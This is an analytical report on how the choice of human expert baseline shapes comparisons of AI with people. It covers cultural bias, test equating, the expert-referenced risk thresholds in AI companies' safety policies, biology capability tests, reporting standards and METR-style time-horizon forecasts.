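In the opening example of eight biologists, the AI beat the typical one, lost to the best, and would have lost to all eight if they had pooled their correct answers. It might or might not have beaten the biologist whose work it was going to take over. People who ask whether AI is "better than experts" could mean any of these comparisons, and each suits a different decision.

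The typical holder of a credential is the easiest standard to reproduce, because another laboratory can recruit from the same population and check the result. This makes it good for tracking progress over several years, or for testing a claim that refers to a credential, such as "PhD-level". It is less useful to an employer, because people with the same credential differ so much that the employer's own staff may be far from the average.

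A clinic considering a diagnostic system should compare it with whoever reads its X-rays now. In one town that may be a chest specialist, while in another it may be a general doctor, or nobody may be available for days. The same system could make care worse in the first town and much better in the second. For most decisions about using AI, the right standard is the person who would otherwise do the job. The drawback is that a system shown to outperform one clinic's doctors may not outperform another's, and a comparison with the national average can't show whether it does.

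The best available specialist is the right comparison when mistakes are serious enough to justify sending the work elsewhere, or when someone claims that AI can do what no person can. Studying how the best people work can also reveal weaknesses in an AI system that don't show in its average score. In the TasteVal transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, although its overall score was higher than theirs. But few employers or patients can get the best specialist, so performing worse than one is a poor reason to reject a system that would help them.

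A team is the natural standard for work that organisations give to teams, such as designing a bridge or planning a patient's cancer treatment, but AI systems can work in teams too. *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026) compares 1,212 solutions from three open-ended tasks. A single AI was more creative than pairs of people on two tasks and about level with them on the third, while two AIs working together beat the human pairs on all three. Whether AI outperforms the human pairs on the third task therefore depends on how many AIs the evaluator allows. None of the people worked alone, so the experiment can't show how much they gained from having a partner. A reasonable rule is to let the AI use as many copies as the human team's budget would buy, although this could mean comparing thousands of copies with five people.

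Some comparisons assume a person who never fails. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) charts where AI has passed an expert baseline and where people keep an advantage. It sets the human baseline at 100% for office work and for household chores done by robots, because people routinely do such tasks. Real office workers make mistakes and misread instructions, so a measured baseline would be lower, and an AI could outperform them before it reached 100%.

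### "Which Humans?"

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) object more broadly that researchers describe AI models as "human-level" or human-like without specifying which humans, as if people everywhere thought alike. Much of what psychologists know comes from people in societies they call WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. These people are unusual by world standards. For example, they tend to be more individualistic and less deferential to authority.

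Atari and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, sampling 1,000 answers to each, and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. In the 49 countries that had a measure of cultural distance from the United States, people tended to be less similar to GPT the greater that distance was (a correlation of −0.70).

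A second experiment tested thinking style. Given the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in WEIRD societies more often pair words by category (hair and beard), while people elsewhere more often pair them by use (hair and shampoo). On 20 sets like this, GPT's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

These results concern the values and habits of thought of a 2023 model, and newer models may differ. They don't measure skill, because neither way of pairing the words is more correct, whereas a question about reaction rates has the same answer in Lagos and London. On questions of skill, experts from a few rich countries may score higher than a cross-section of the world's experts would, as the computer science scores suggest. In that case, "better than human experts" understates how many experts the AI beats.

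The criticism applies more strongly to open-ended work. The standards for a good lesson plan, a polite letter to a client or a considerate talk with a dying patient's family depend partly on where the work is done. GDPval's occupations came from the American economy, and Microsoft's physicians practised in the United States and Britain. A model that meets the standards of professionals there might not satisfy professionals in Ethiopia, and finding out would require Ethiopian experts both to do the work and to grade it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose any feature of their recruitment that is likely to bias the sample, such as drawing every expert from one research group. Evaluators should also disclose when all their experts come from one or two countries.

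### Putting separate groups on one scale

Evaluators could measure the gap between groups of experts instead of guessing it. Exam boards have a similar problem when two groups of candidates sit different versions of an exam, because one group's higher average could mean better candidates or easier questions. One solution is an anchor test, a short set of questions that both groups answer. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work on testing, calls this design "nonequivalent groups with anchor test".

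Suppose a laboratory in Leeds tests local chemists on test X, and a laboratory in Lyon tests local chemists on test Y. Both groups average 60 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10. An AI scores 56 on X and 64 on Y, so the Leeds laboratory reports that the AI is worse than expert chemists, and the Lyon laboratory reports that it is better.

Both groups then answer the same 20 anchor questions. The Leeds chemists average 12, with an SD of 5, and the Lyon chemists average 8. In Leeds, a difference of one SD is 5 questions on the anchor and 10 points on test X, so each anchor question is worth 2 points:

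expected score on X = 60 + (10/5) × (anchor score − 12)

With an anchor score of 8, we would expect the Lyon chemists to average 52 on test X. They averaged 60 on test Y, so Y is about 8 points easier. The AI's 64 on Y is equivalent to about 56 on X, which matches its actual score there. The two laboratories' results are consistent because both fit an AI that is better than the average chemist in Lyon and worse than the average chemist in Leeds.

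In *Traditional Equating Methodology*, Kolen (2025) explains three ways to convert scores. Mean equating adds the same number of points to every score. Linear equating, which the example uses, also adjusts for a difference in spread. Equipercentile equating matches scores that have the same percentile, which helps when the two distributions have different shapes. Strictly, "equating" applies to versions of one test that measure the same thing. Two laboratories' separate chemistry tests would need linking, a looser conversion with less reliable results.

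An anchor test works only if it covers the same skills as the main tests and is equally fair to both groups. If most of its questions were about biochemistry, a group of organic chemists would look weaker than they are. Translation can also make a question harder in one language than in another. Small groups make the comparison imprecise. With 12 randomly chosen experts per group, the 95% confidence interval for a measured gap of 0.8 SD would run from about 0 to 1.6 SD. Narrowing the interval to ±0.3 SD would take about 85 experts per group, more than most evaluators recruit.

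A shared bank of questions would let evaluators split this cost. Once enough people had answered the questions to establish their difficulty, each evaluator could add a few to a new test and use the Rasch model to estimate the ability of the group taking it. If one group got 50% of a set of equally hard questions right and another got 31%, their estimated abilities would differ by 0.8 units on the Rasch scale, even if the two groups never took the same full test.

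AI models can provide a link too. The experts in TasteVal were so far ahead of old models such as GPT-4 that a direct comparison couldn't rank those models properly. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore used three references, GPT-4, the human experts and Claude Opus 5.0, and compared each model with the one closest to it in release date. (They gave the experts the release date of Opus 4.8.) To convert between two references, they used models close enough in ability to both to be measured against each. The conversion differed by up to a factor of nine between tasks, so they calculated it separately for each task.

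Evaluators could link two groups of experts in a similar way, by giving the same AI models both groups' tests. This would cost far less than recruiting people for an anchor test, but it assumes that if one test is easier for AI, it is easier for people by the same amount. Checking that assumption requires having some people take both tests.

### Scales tied to a stated population

Two recent projects try to measure AI against one stated population on every test. In one, Burnell and colleagues would compare AI with adults who finished secondary school on ten mental faculties. They describe a system above the median on all ten as matching at least half of the sample. This understates the system's performance, because few people are above the median on everything. If scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in 11 would be above the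 median on all ten.

Romero and colleagues, who use the whole world's population as their comparison group, checked their extrapolation by giving language models one subgroup's success rate on each question and asking for the rate among everyone who took the test. On short reasoning puzzles, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the subgroup's unadjusted rate. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points. These estimates correlated with the true rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7, whereas the unadjusted rates correlated at about 0.83. The language models therefore seem to have made the estimates worse on the test where differences between countries matter most. Errors also grew with cultural distance, as one would expect from *Which Humans?*.

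The project also shows how much calibration can change what a label means. On the original scales, a tenth as many people were supposed to succeed at each level as at the level below, so one person in 1,000 would manage a level-3 question. For knowledge, Romero and colleagues estimate that the fraction is about a fifth, so one person in 133 would manage level 3. For attention, they estimate that it is about a seventeenth. An AI at level 3 on both scales would therefore be far more exceptional in attention than in knowledge.

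A world-population scale suits claims about people in general better than claims about experts. Its reference group includes babies and people with dementia, as Romero and colleagues acknowledge, so an average score on it is a low standard for a healthy, educated adult. Most of the human data also come from school tests and short reasoning puzzles, which contain few questions that only a specialist could answer, so the scale has the least evidence at the levels where experts work.

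## Expert baselines in tests of dangerous capabilities

AI companies and governments test new models for skills that could help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks. They often compare the models with experts, partly because some companies' safety rules refer to what an expert can do. A badly chosen expert baseline can therefore affect when a company strengthens its safeguards or holds a model back.

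### Risk thresholds that refer to experts

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July lists capability thresholds and the protections each calls for. The threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons covers AI that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. The threshold for new kinds covers AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that currently limits their development. A model reaches this second threshold if a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred "world-leading specialists".

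In footnotes, Anthropic describes such a team as having millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top programmes. "Otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the year stops later improvements in everyday AI tools from making a new model's contribution look smaller.

For AI research, the company uses its own staff as the standard. A model reaches the threshold if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. A doubling in the pace of AI progress also counts if automated research is a plausible cause.

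Small changes in wording can move these thresholds. Until May 2026, the threshold for new weapons referred to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change. Anthropic presented the revision as a clarification that would track the threat more closely. But models will probably take longer to reach the new threshold, because a model could speed up a team that already has an expert without being able to replace that expert.

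The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at "Critical" it also requires safeguards during development. The company was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Some of the framework's thresholds don't require a comparison with humans. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one way to reach Critical in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Testers can check this by letting the model try, and OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical.

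When a threshold refers to experts, the people who take the test are rarely the kind of experts it describes. Most expert baselines come from ordinary PhD holders. A model that scores below them is unlikely to replace a world-leading specialist, so a low score helps rule out the danger. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes expert performance as a natural cutoff for this purpose.

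A high score is much weaker evidence that the danger exists. If 30,000 scientists worked in the relevant fields, the top 1% would be 300 people. To show that a model performs above the 99th percentile, safety testers need to compare it with 299 randomly chosen people, far more than they recruit.

### The AI Security Institute's biology and chemistry baselines

The UK's AI Security Institute also has a private set of more than 280 chemistry questions, on which experts averaged 48%, compared with 38% on its similar biology set. Some of these experts may not have had PhDs, because the institute also accepted "equivalent professionals", such as someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy.

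The questions include laboratory techniques and experiment design, and a policy specialist may know a lot about regulation and threats but little about why an experiment failed. Suppose a fifth of the biology group were policy specialists who averaged 20%, and the rest were scientists who averaged 42.5%. Including the policy specialists would lower the baseline from 42.5% to 38%. The institute doesn't give the actual proportion of policy specialists beside its scores.

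The best models' lead of "up to 60%" in biology is relative to the experts' score and equals 23 percentage points. In 2022, models scored 40% below the experts on the same relative measure, which means they got about 23% of the marks.

Relative scores are hard to compare between tests because they depend on how well the experts did, and the largest relative leads are possible only where experts score poorly. A raw score of 61% is 60% above the biology baseline but only 27% above the chemistry one. On one of the institute's image-based tasks, the experts scored 64%, so a perfect score would be only 56% higher.

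The models' lead was bigger on questions about fixing failed experiments, which are closer to practical laboratory work. Experts scored 44% on these in biology and 38% in chemistry. The most advanced models scored almost 90% higher than the experts did in biology, or roughly 83%. A model first beat the experts at troubleshooting in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model the institute tested did so.

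Low expert scores leave room to measure models that are better than the experts, and the institute made the questions difficult on purpose. But the experts may have lost marks because of the grading, as well as on questions outside their specialty. AI models grade the troubleshooting answers, and the institute says it is still working on checking such graders. If the graders reward completeness, an expert who writes two correct sentences could score lower than a model that writes a page.

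### The Virology Capabilities Test

The experts who set the human baseline for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) answered questions in their own areas, which largely removes the problem of mismatched specialties. The test comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. It covers practical problems in laboratory work and excludes explicitly hazardous material.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the expert virologists who took the test had not seen the questions before and had 15 to 30 minutes for each one. They could use any resources except language models and colleagues, and they averaged 22.2%. The leading model when the test came out did better than 94% of the virologists, even within their own sub-areas.

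These conditions are more generous than those of many baselines. The virologists could look things up, unlike the physicians in Microsoft's diagnosis study, and none of them had to answer questions from an unfamiliar part of the field. The average therefore reflects specialists working within their own subjects, while a model has to match it across all of those subjects. However, the virologists could not consult colleagues, which is a common way for scientists to solve laboratory problems.

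The scoring rule probably explains much of why specialists with internet access scored only 22%. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and a test-taker must pick all the correct ones and none of the others. On a question with six statements, someone who judges each one correctly with probability 0.78, independently of the rest, would get the whole question right only about 22% of the time (0.78<sup>6</sup>).

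All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies the gap between models and people. SecureBio found scores of 35% for OpenAI's o1 and 44% for o3, and OpenAI reports 57.8% for GPT-6 Astra, excluding questions the model refused. Assuming six statements per question, Astra would be right about 91% of individual statements, compared with 78% for the virologists. That 13-point advantage matters because one wrong step can ruin an experiment, but it is smaller than the 36-point gap between Astra's overall score and the virologists' 22%.

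A model may outscore experts without enabling its users to do the same. Zhang and colleagues had ten people from non-science backgrounds answer difficult biology questions, sometimes with several AI models and sometimes with only the internet. On VCT they scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which is above the virologists' average. The novices had ample time while the experts had at most half an hour per question, so some of the novices' lead may come from persistence.

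On a related molecular biology test, however, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, experts scored 32.5%, and novices with AI scored 25.3%. Anyone who looked only at the model's score would have overestimated what these novices could do with AI. For a threshold about people with basic technical backgrounds, the more relevant baseline is similar people without the model. The AI Security Institute made this comparison for writing laboratory protocols and found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol of those without it (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

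### Early and late alarms

If a company strengthens its safeguards when a model passes the expert baseline, it will act sooner with a weak baseline than with a strong one. On VCT, where the virologists averaged 22%, o1 would have triggered the stronger safeguards. If a stronger group of experts had averaged 50%, neither o1 nor o3 would have triggered them, but Astra would have.

The case for a low baseline is that adding safeguards too late could lead to many deaths, while adding them too early wastes money and frustrates biologists with legitimate questions. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, can't take them back. McCaslin and colleagues point out that models also tend to improve after release as people find better ways to use them, so a model that scores just below the threshold may later cross it.

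A simple calculation shows how much caution this could justify. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, and suppose that missing a dangerous model is β times as bad as a false alarm. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × β, and acting has an expected cost of 1 − p. Acting is therefore better when

p > 1 / (1 + β)

The average radiologist in the pneumonia study treated a miss as 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. With that weighting, the company should act once the probability exceeds 13%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, it should act once the probability exceeds 1%.

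One argument for a high baseline is that if every model reaches the baseline, as already happens with the AI Security Institute's troubleshooting baseline, the result can't help anyone decide which models need the strictest controls. Frequent false alarms may also lead people to ignore a real one. And since these tests take place on a screen and involve no hands-on experiments, a result that matches an average expert's may exaggerate the danger. For Anthropic's threshold on new weapons, a high baseline is also closer to the specialists the policy describes.

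Both sides have good arguments about where to set the alarm threshold, but neither has a reason to measure experts badly. An evaluator who wants an early warning can recruit strong experts, give them enough time, and set the threshold at 70% of their score, so that everyone can see the safety margin and debate its size. If the margin comes from tired or mismatched baseliners, its size is unknown. McCaslin and colleagues warn that failing to get people's best performance can produce an artificially low baseline and overstate a model's risk.

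TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions about errors in laboratory procedures that aren't available online. OpenAI gave the test to 12 independent PhD experts and set its indicative threshold at their 80th percentile, 36.4%, which is a stricter standard than their average. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals.

With only 12 people, the 80th-percentile threshold is close to the third-best score. If the 12 were a random sample, the third-best person could plausibly be anywhere from the 52nd to the 95th percentile of all such experts. Astra's lead is large enough that this uncertainty may not have changed the outcome, but a model at 38% would have been much harder to judge.

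For some tests of Critical biological capability, OpenAI relies on expert opinion instead of expert scores. In three of these tests, a model predicts the results of unpublished experiments. OpenAI set provisional thresholds for the three after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for one it also used a statistical baseline. Astra did not reach any of the three thresholds. The experts' answers are estimates, although specialists may be well placed to say which score would be worrying. OpenAI acknowledges that setting these thresholds is difficult.

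### What evaluators report about their experts

Readers can judge a baseline's strength only if evaluators describe it. STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, sets two levels of disclosure for chemical and biological tests. The table gives its main requirements for human baselines.

| | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | How many took the test, their fields, and their education or experience | How evaluators recruited them, and any likely bias |
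| Scores | A suitable summary, such as the average | A measure of uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any important differences from the AI's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How evaluators motivated people, how long they actually spent, and any problems |

A company has to put this information in its own report, even if another organisation tested the people. A company without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. Acceptable reasons include high cost, legal limits, and evidence that weaker models have already far outscored experts. McCaslin and colleagues caution against relying on comparisons with other models, because each new model can look only slightly more capable than the last even as capabilities reach a dangerous level.

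STREAM also asks companies to state what results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they committed to this in advance. In the standard's invented example, a company tells two government institutes beforehand that it will raise a model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the average expert on two or more tests, which would count as evidence but would not be enough on its own to raise the rating.

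The standard covers only reporting, so a company could earn full credit for an honest description of a poor baseline.

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues checked the safety reports for three models released that spring against the STREAM standard: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the summary, but none met the other seven. None gave an example question, full details of how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or specific results that would have changed the conclusion.

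Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but left out human scores. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for the six tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three and about the same on the others. Readers of the original report could see that the model had improved, but not that it had reached the level of human experts.

As Reed and colleagues acknowledge, that comparison is flawed because the virologists had to find every correct statement in each VCT question, while Gemini only had to choose one answer from several. OpenAI had also used the easier format for o3. In that format, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so the newer model seemed no better. In the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The virologists scored 22% in the harder format, so o3 led them by 22 points under the same rules, not the 37 points suggested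 by its score in the easier format.

Reed and colleagues all helped to write STREAM, the checklist they used to judge the companies. They tried to limit any bias by having two people assess most of the tests independently and by sending their findings to the companies for comment. The reports they chose were more detailed than most, so the average safety report of the time was probably worse.

Reports from 2026 still describe expert baselines unevenly. The GPT-6 Astra system card gives the number of baseliners on TroubleshootingBench, their qualification and the statistic OpenAI used. It doesn't give their time limit, their resources, how OpenAI recruited them or a confidence interval beside the score. The card also reports Astra's VCT score of 57.8% without the virologists' score next to it, so readers have to know already that Astra's score is more than twice the expert average.

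The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) handles VCT more carefully. The developers tested their language model only on questions without images, which excluded 172 of the 279 in the full test. They acknowledge this limit and give the experts' score on the same text-only questions, 21.1%, rather than on the whole test. The two expert scores differ by only about a point here, but readers needed the text-only score to know that. For a related test on human pathogens, the developers also disclose that the experts answered only the questions in their own specialties.

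## How the choice of baseline moves forecasts

Safety testers check whether a model has passed an expert baseline, and forecasters predict when one will. Choosing different experts for the baseline changes the predicted date, and two short formulas give the approximate size of the change.

### From a gap in skill to a gap in time

If the best AI score on a test rises by g points a month, it passes a baseline of B<sub>1</sub> points first and a higher baseline of B<sub>2</sub> points later:

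delay in months = (B<sub>2</sub> − B<sub>1</sub>) / g

On the AI Security Institute's biology questions, the best models gained roughly one percentage point a month between 2022 and late 2025. The experts averaged 38%, but a group 0.8 standard deviations more skilled might have averaged 58%, a score the models would have reached about 20 months later. Scores on GPQA Diamond were rising faster, so choosing between two expert baselines 11.5 points apart changed the date when models matched experts by at most seven months.

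This formula assumes steady gains, but gains usually slow near a test's maximum score. Many forecasters therefore use a measure with no maximum, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. At that rate, a model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

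Suppose the horizon doubles every D months, but the people who set the task times were k times slower than the experts a forecaster has in mind. The horizon is then k times too long, and AI will reach any given level later than the forecast by

delay in months = D × log<sub>2</sub>(k)

Here log<sub>2</sub>(k) is the number of doublings in a factor of k, so a factor of 8 is three doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months and the baseliners were eight times too slow, the forecast is a year too early.

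### How METR builds a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) explains how METR calculates them. The researchers collected 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the right file from a list, take seconds, and many of the longest take eight hours or more.

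A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Each model attempts each task about eight times. The researchers then fit a curve to its results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(ln h − ln t)</sup>)

In this formula, t is the task's length, h is the model's horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. The horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

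OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress has since sped up, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

METR hired professionals for the tasks that take a minute or more, and its own staff timed the shorter ones. The professionals had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR paid them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. The researchers estimated times for the 21 tasks that had no usable measurement.

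For the largest group of tasks, Kwa and colleagues at METR based task times on the 286 successful attempts out of roughly 460. They left out failures because the pay scheme encouraged people to abandon a difficult task and earn more on another, so many failures are weak evidence of how long the work takes. But dropping failures makes tasks look shorter. If three people would need 2, 4 and 16 hours, the task's length, taken as the geometric mean, is about 5 hours. If the slowest person gives up, the length falls to 2.8 hours, and a model that can do the task gets credit for a shorter one.

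ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. At the current doubling time, this means AI reached each horizon one to two months earlier than METR's figures suggest.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the human baseliners, counting their failures the same way as a model's. It came to only about an hour and a half, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. By that standard, o3 had already overtaken them in 2025. The researchers consider the figure artificially low because people often gave up on tasks they could probably have done.

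### Contractors and a project's own maintainers

METR's baseliners are skilled, but they are new to the code they work on. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the maintainers of one of METR's software projects, who knew it well, on real jobs from that project. They had times from both groups for four jobs. The marks in the table are the maintainers' assessments of the contractors' work. A mark of 0.25 means the work needed minor changes before the maintainers could use it.

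| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | About 5.5 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, part 2 | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min | 0.75 |

The paper reports that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. For a forecast about maintainers, the formula gives a delay of 8 to 15 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months. The 8-month figure comes from the contractor whose work wasn't ready to use, and the other three ratios give 14 to 15 months.

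However, the extra time was similar on all four jobs, at 64 to 93 minutes. This suggests that getting to know the project may have taken about the same time regardless of the job's length. On a job that takes a maintainer eight hours, an extra 80 minutes would mean the contractor takes only 1.17 times as long, which would delay the forecast by less than a month. Four jobs are too few to settle this, and bigger jobs may require learning more of the code.

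The ratio also doesn't apply directly to METR's main tasks, because METR designed those to need little background knowledge. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer. The contractors' times predicted the models' results on the four jobs better than the maintainers' times did, which fits that reading. Issue 11 involved writing simple comments in ten files, and no model completed it in about 30 attempts.

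### Errors that change with task length

If baseliners are too slow by the same factor on every task, the measured horizon is too long but its growth rate is correct. If the factor increases with task length, the growth rate is wrong too. In the example below, the true horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months.

| | True horizon | Baseliners always 4 times too slow | Baseliners' error grows with task length |
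|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| After 4 months | 2 hours | 8 hours | 2.5 hours |
| After 8 months | 4 hours | 16 hours | 6.3 hours |
| After 12 months | 8 hours | 32 hours | 16 hours |
| Doubling time | 4 months | 4 months | 3 months |

The constant error makes every forecast eight months too early. The growing error starts at zero, makes the forecast for an eight-hour horizon three months too early, and gets worse as the forecaster looks further ahead.

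Kwa and colleagues illustrate the difference with o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At the rate of progress then, reaching a horizon of one month of work (167 hours) would take 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would add 0.6 years, but doubling the doubling time would add another 4.8 years.

The task times for SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bugs from open-source software, are estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. When METR timed contractors on four of the easiest bugs, they averaged 33 minutes, more than eight times the 3.9 minutes METR had derived from the estimates. On two harder bugs, they averaged 132 minutes, close to the expected 120.

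Horizons doubled about every 70 days when measured with the time estimates for SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. Low estimates for easy bugs reduce the horizons of older models most, so later progress looks faster. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes, respectively. The two sets of tasks also contain different kinds of work, so the time estimates may not explain the whole difference.

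ErnestScribbler's reanalysis is more reassuring about METR's main trend, whose doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A baseline error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, moving forecast dates by about four months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger baseliners. If METR did, the longest tasks look shorter than they are, and AI is improving faster than the trend suggests.

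Even if human times were measured perfectly, equal proportional increases in task length may not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On 5- to 15-minute tasks, METR's baseliners spent a quarter to three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which may partly explain the result. Between 2 and 30 minutes, the log<sub>2</sub>(k) formula would overstate the delay.

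### Why longer tasks are harder to measure

In their November 2026 post, Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. Once models reach that level, comparing them with the human result no longer shows how much better one model is than another.

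People still do better on some work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These comparisons require human graders, who take longer than a program that checks whether code works.

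Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. Two attempts at each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours, more than the 2,529 hours people spent on METR's whole 2025 study. At the $119 an hour that TasteVal's baseliners cost, the total would be about $380,000, even if nobody fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased its number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

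Even after this increase, the results for the best models were very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 12 times the bottom, a gap of about 3.6 doublings. At the current pace, that equals 13 months of progress, almost as much as the largest difference between contractors and maintainers. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that researchers more often have to guess how long humans take when the tasks are long.

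In January, Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March Cotra thought that was much too conservative. In November, METR measured a horizon of 27 hours, close to the original prediction, but it used different tasks, so the result doesn't show which view was right.

### The AI Security Institute's cyber horizons

The AI Security Institute (AISI) calculates similar horizons for finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. It timed experts on over a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous November, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

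If all the human times are double their true values, AI will reach each horizon 4.7 months, or one doubling time, later than the trend suggests. If they are accurate for 15-minute tasks but double the true values for eight-hour ones, the estimated growth rate is also wrong. The trend would show five doublings in 23.5 months, from 15 minutes to eight hours, but the true horizon would have doubled only four times, so the true doubling time would be 5.9 months.

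The longest tasks warrant the most caution. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few human completion times for them. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five, so these tasks can't measure the upper limit of either model's ability. AISI also had to limit each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that models process), because success rates without the limit were too high to calculate a time horizon.

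The trend depends less on which models AISI includes. Leaving out any one of the earlier models still gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months.

### Human groups on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale of AI ability. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to place people on the framework behind it by entering published human scores as if each group of people were another model. This would let forecasters predict when AI will surpass a given kind of expert on technical and scientific tests in general.

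| Group | Estimated capability | When AI passed or would pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Nearly reached when the lab wrote |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027, by forecast |

The choice of expert matters far more here than in the earlier examples. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 2.81. To reach 4.53 by October 2027, AI scores would have to rise by about 0.066 a month. At that rate, AI would match a committee six or seven months later than it would match the domain expert, and a top performer about two and a half years later.

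Most of the groups have only two to four results. The top performers are the best player on GeoBench, a geography test, and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist who took a mathematics test. One of the three results for domain experts is an estimate by a test's authors. The lab gives a 95% confidence interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for when AI will pass the top performers, which seems far too narrow for a standard that two people set in unrelated subjects.

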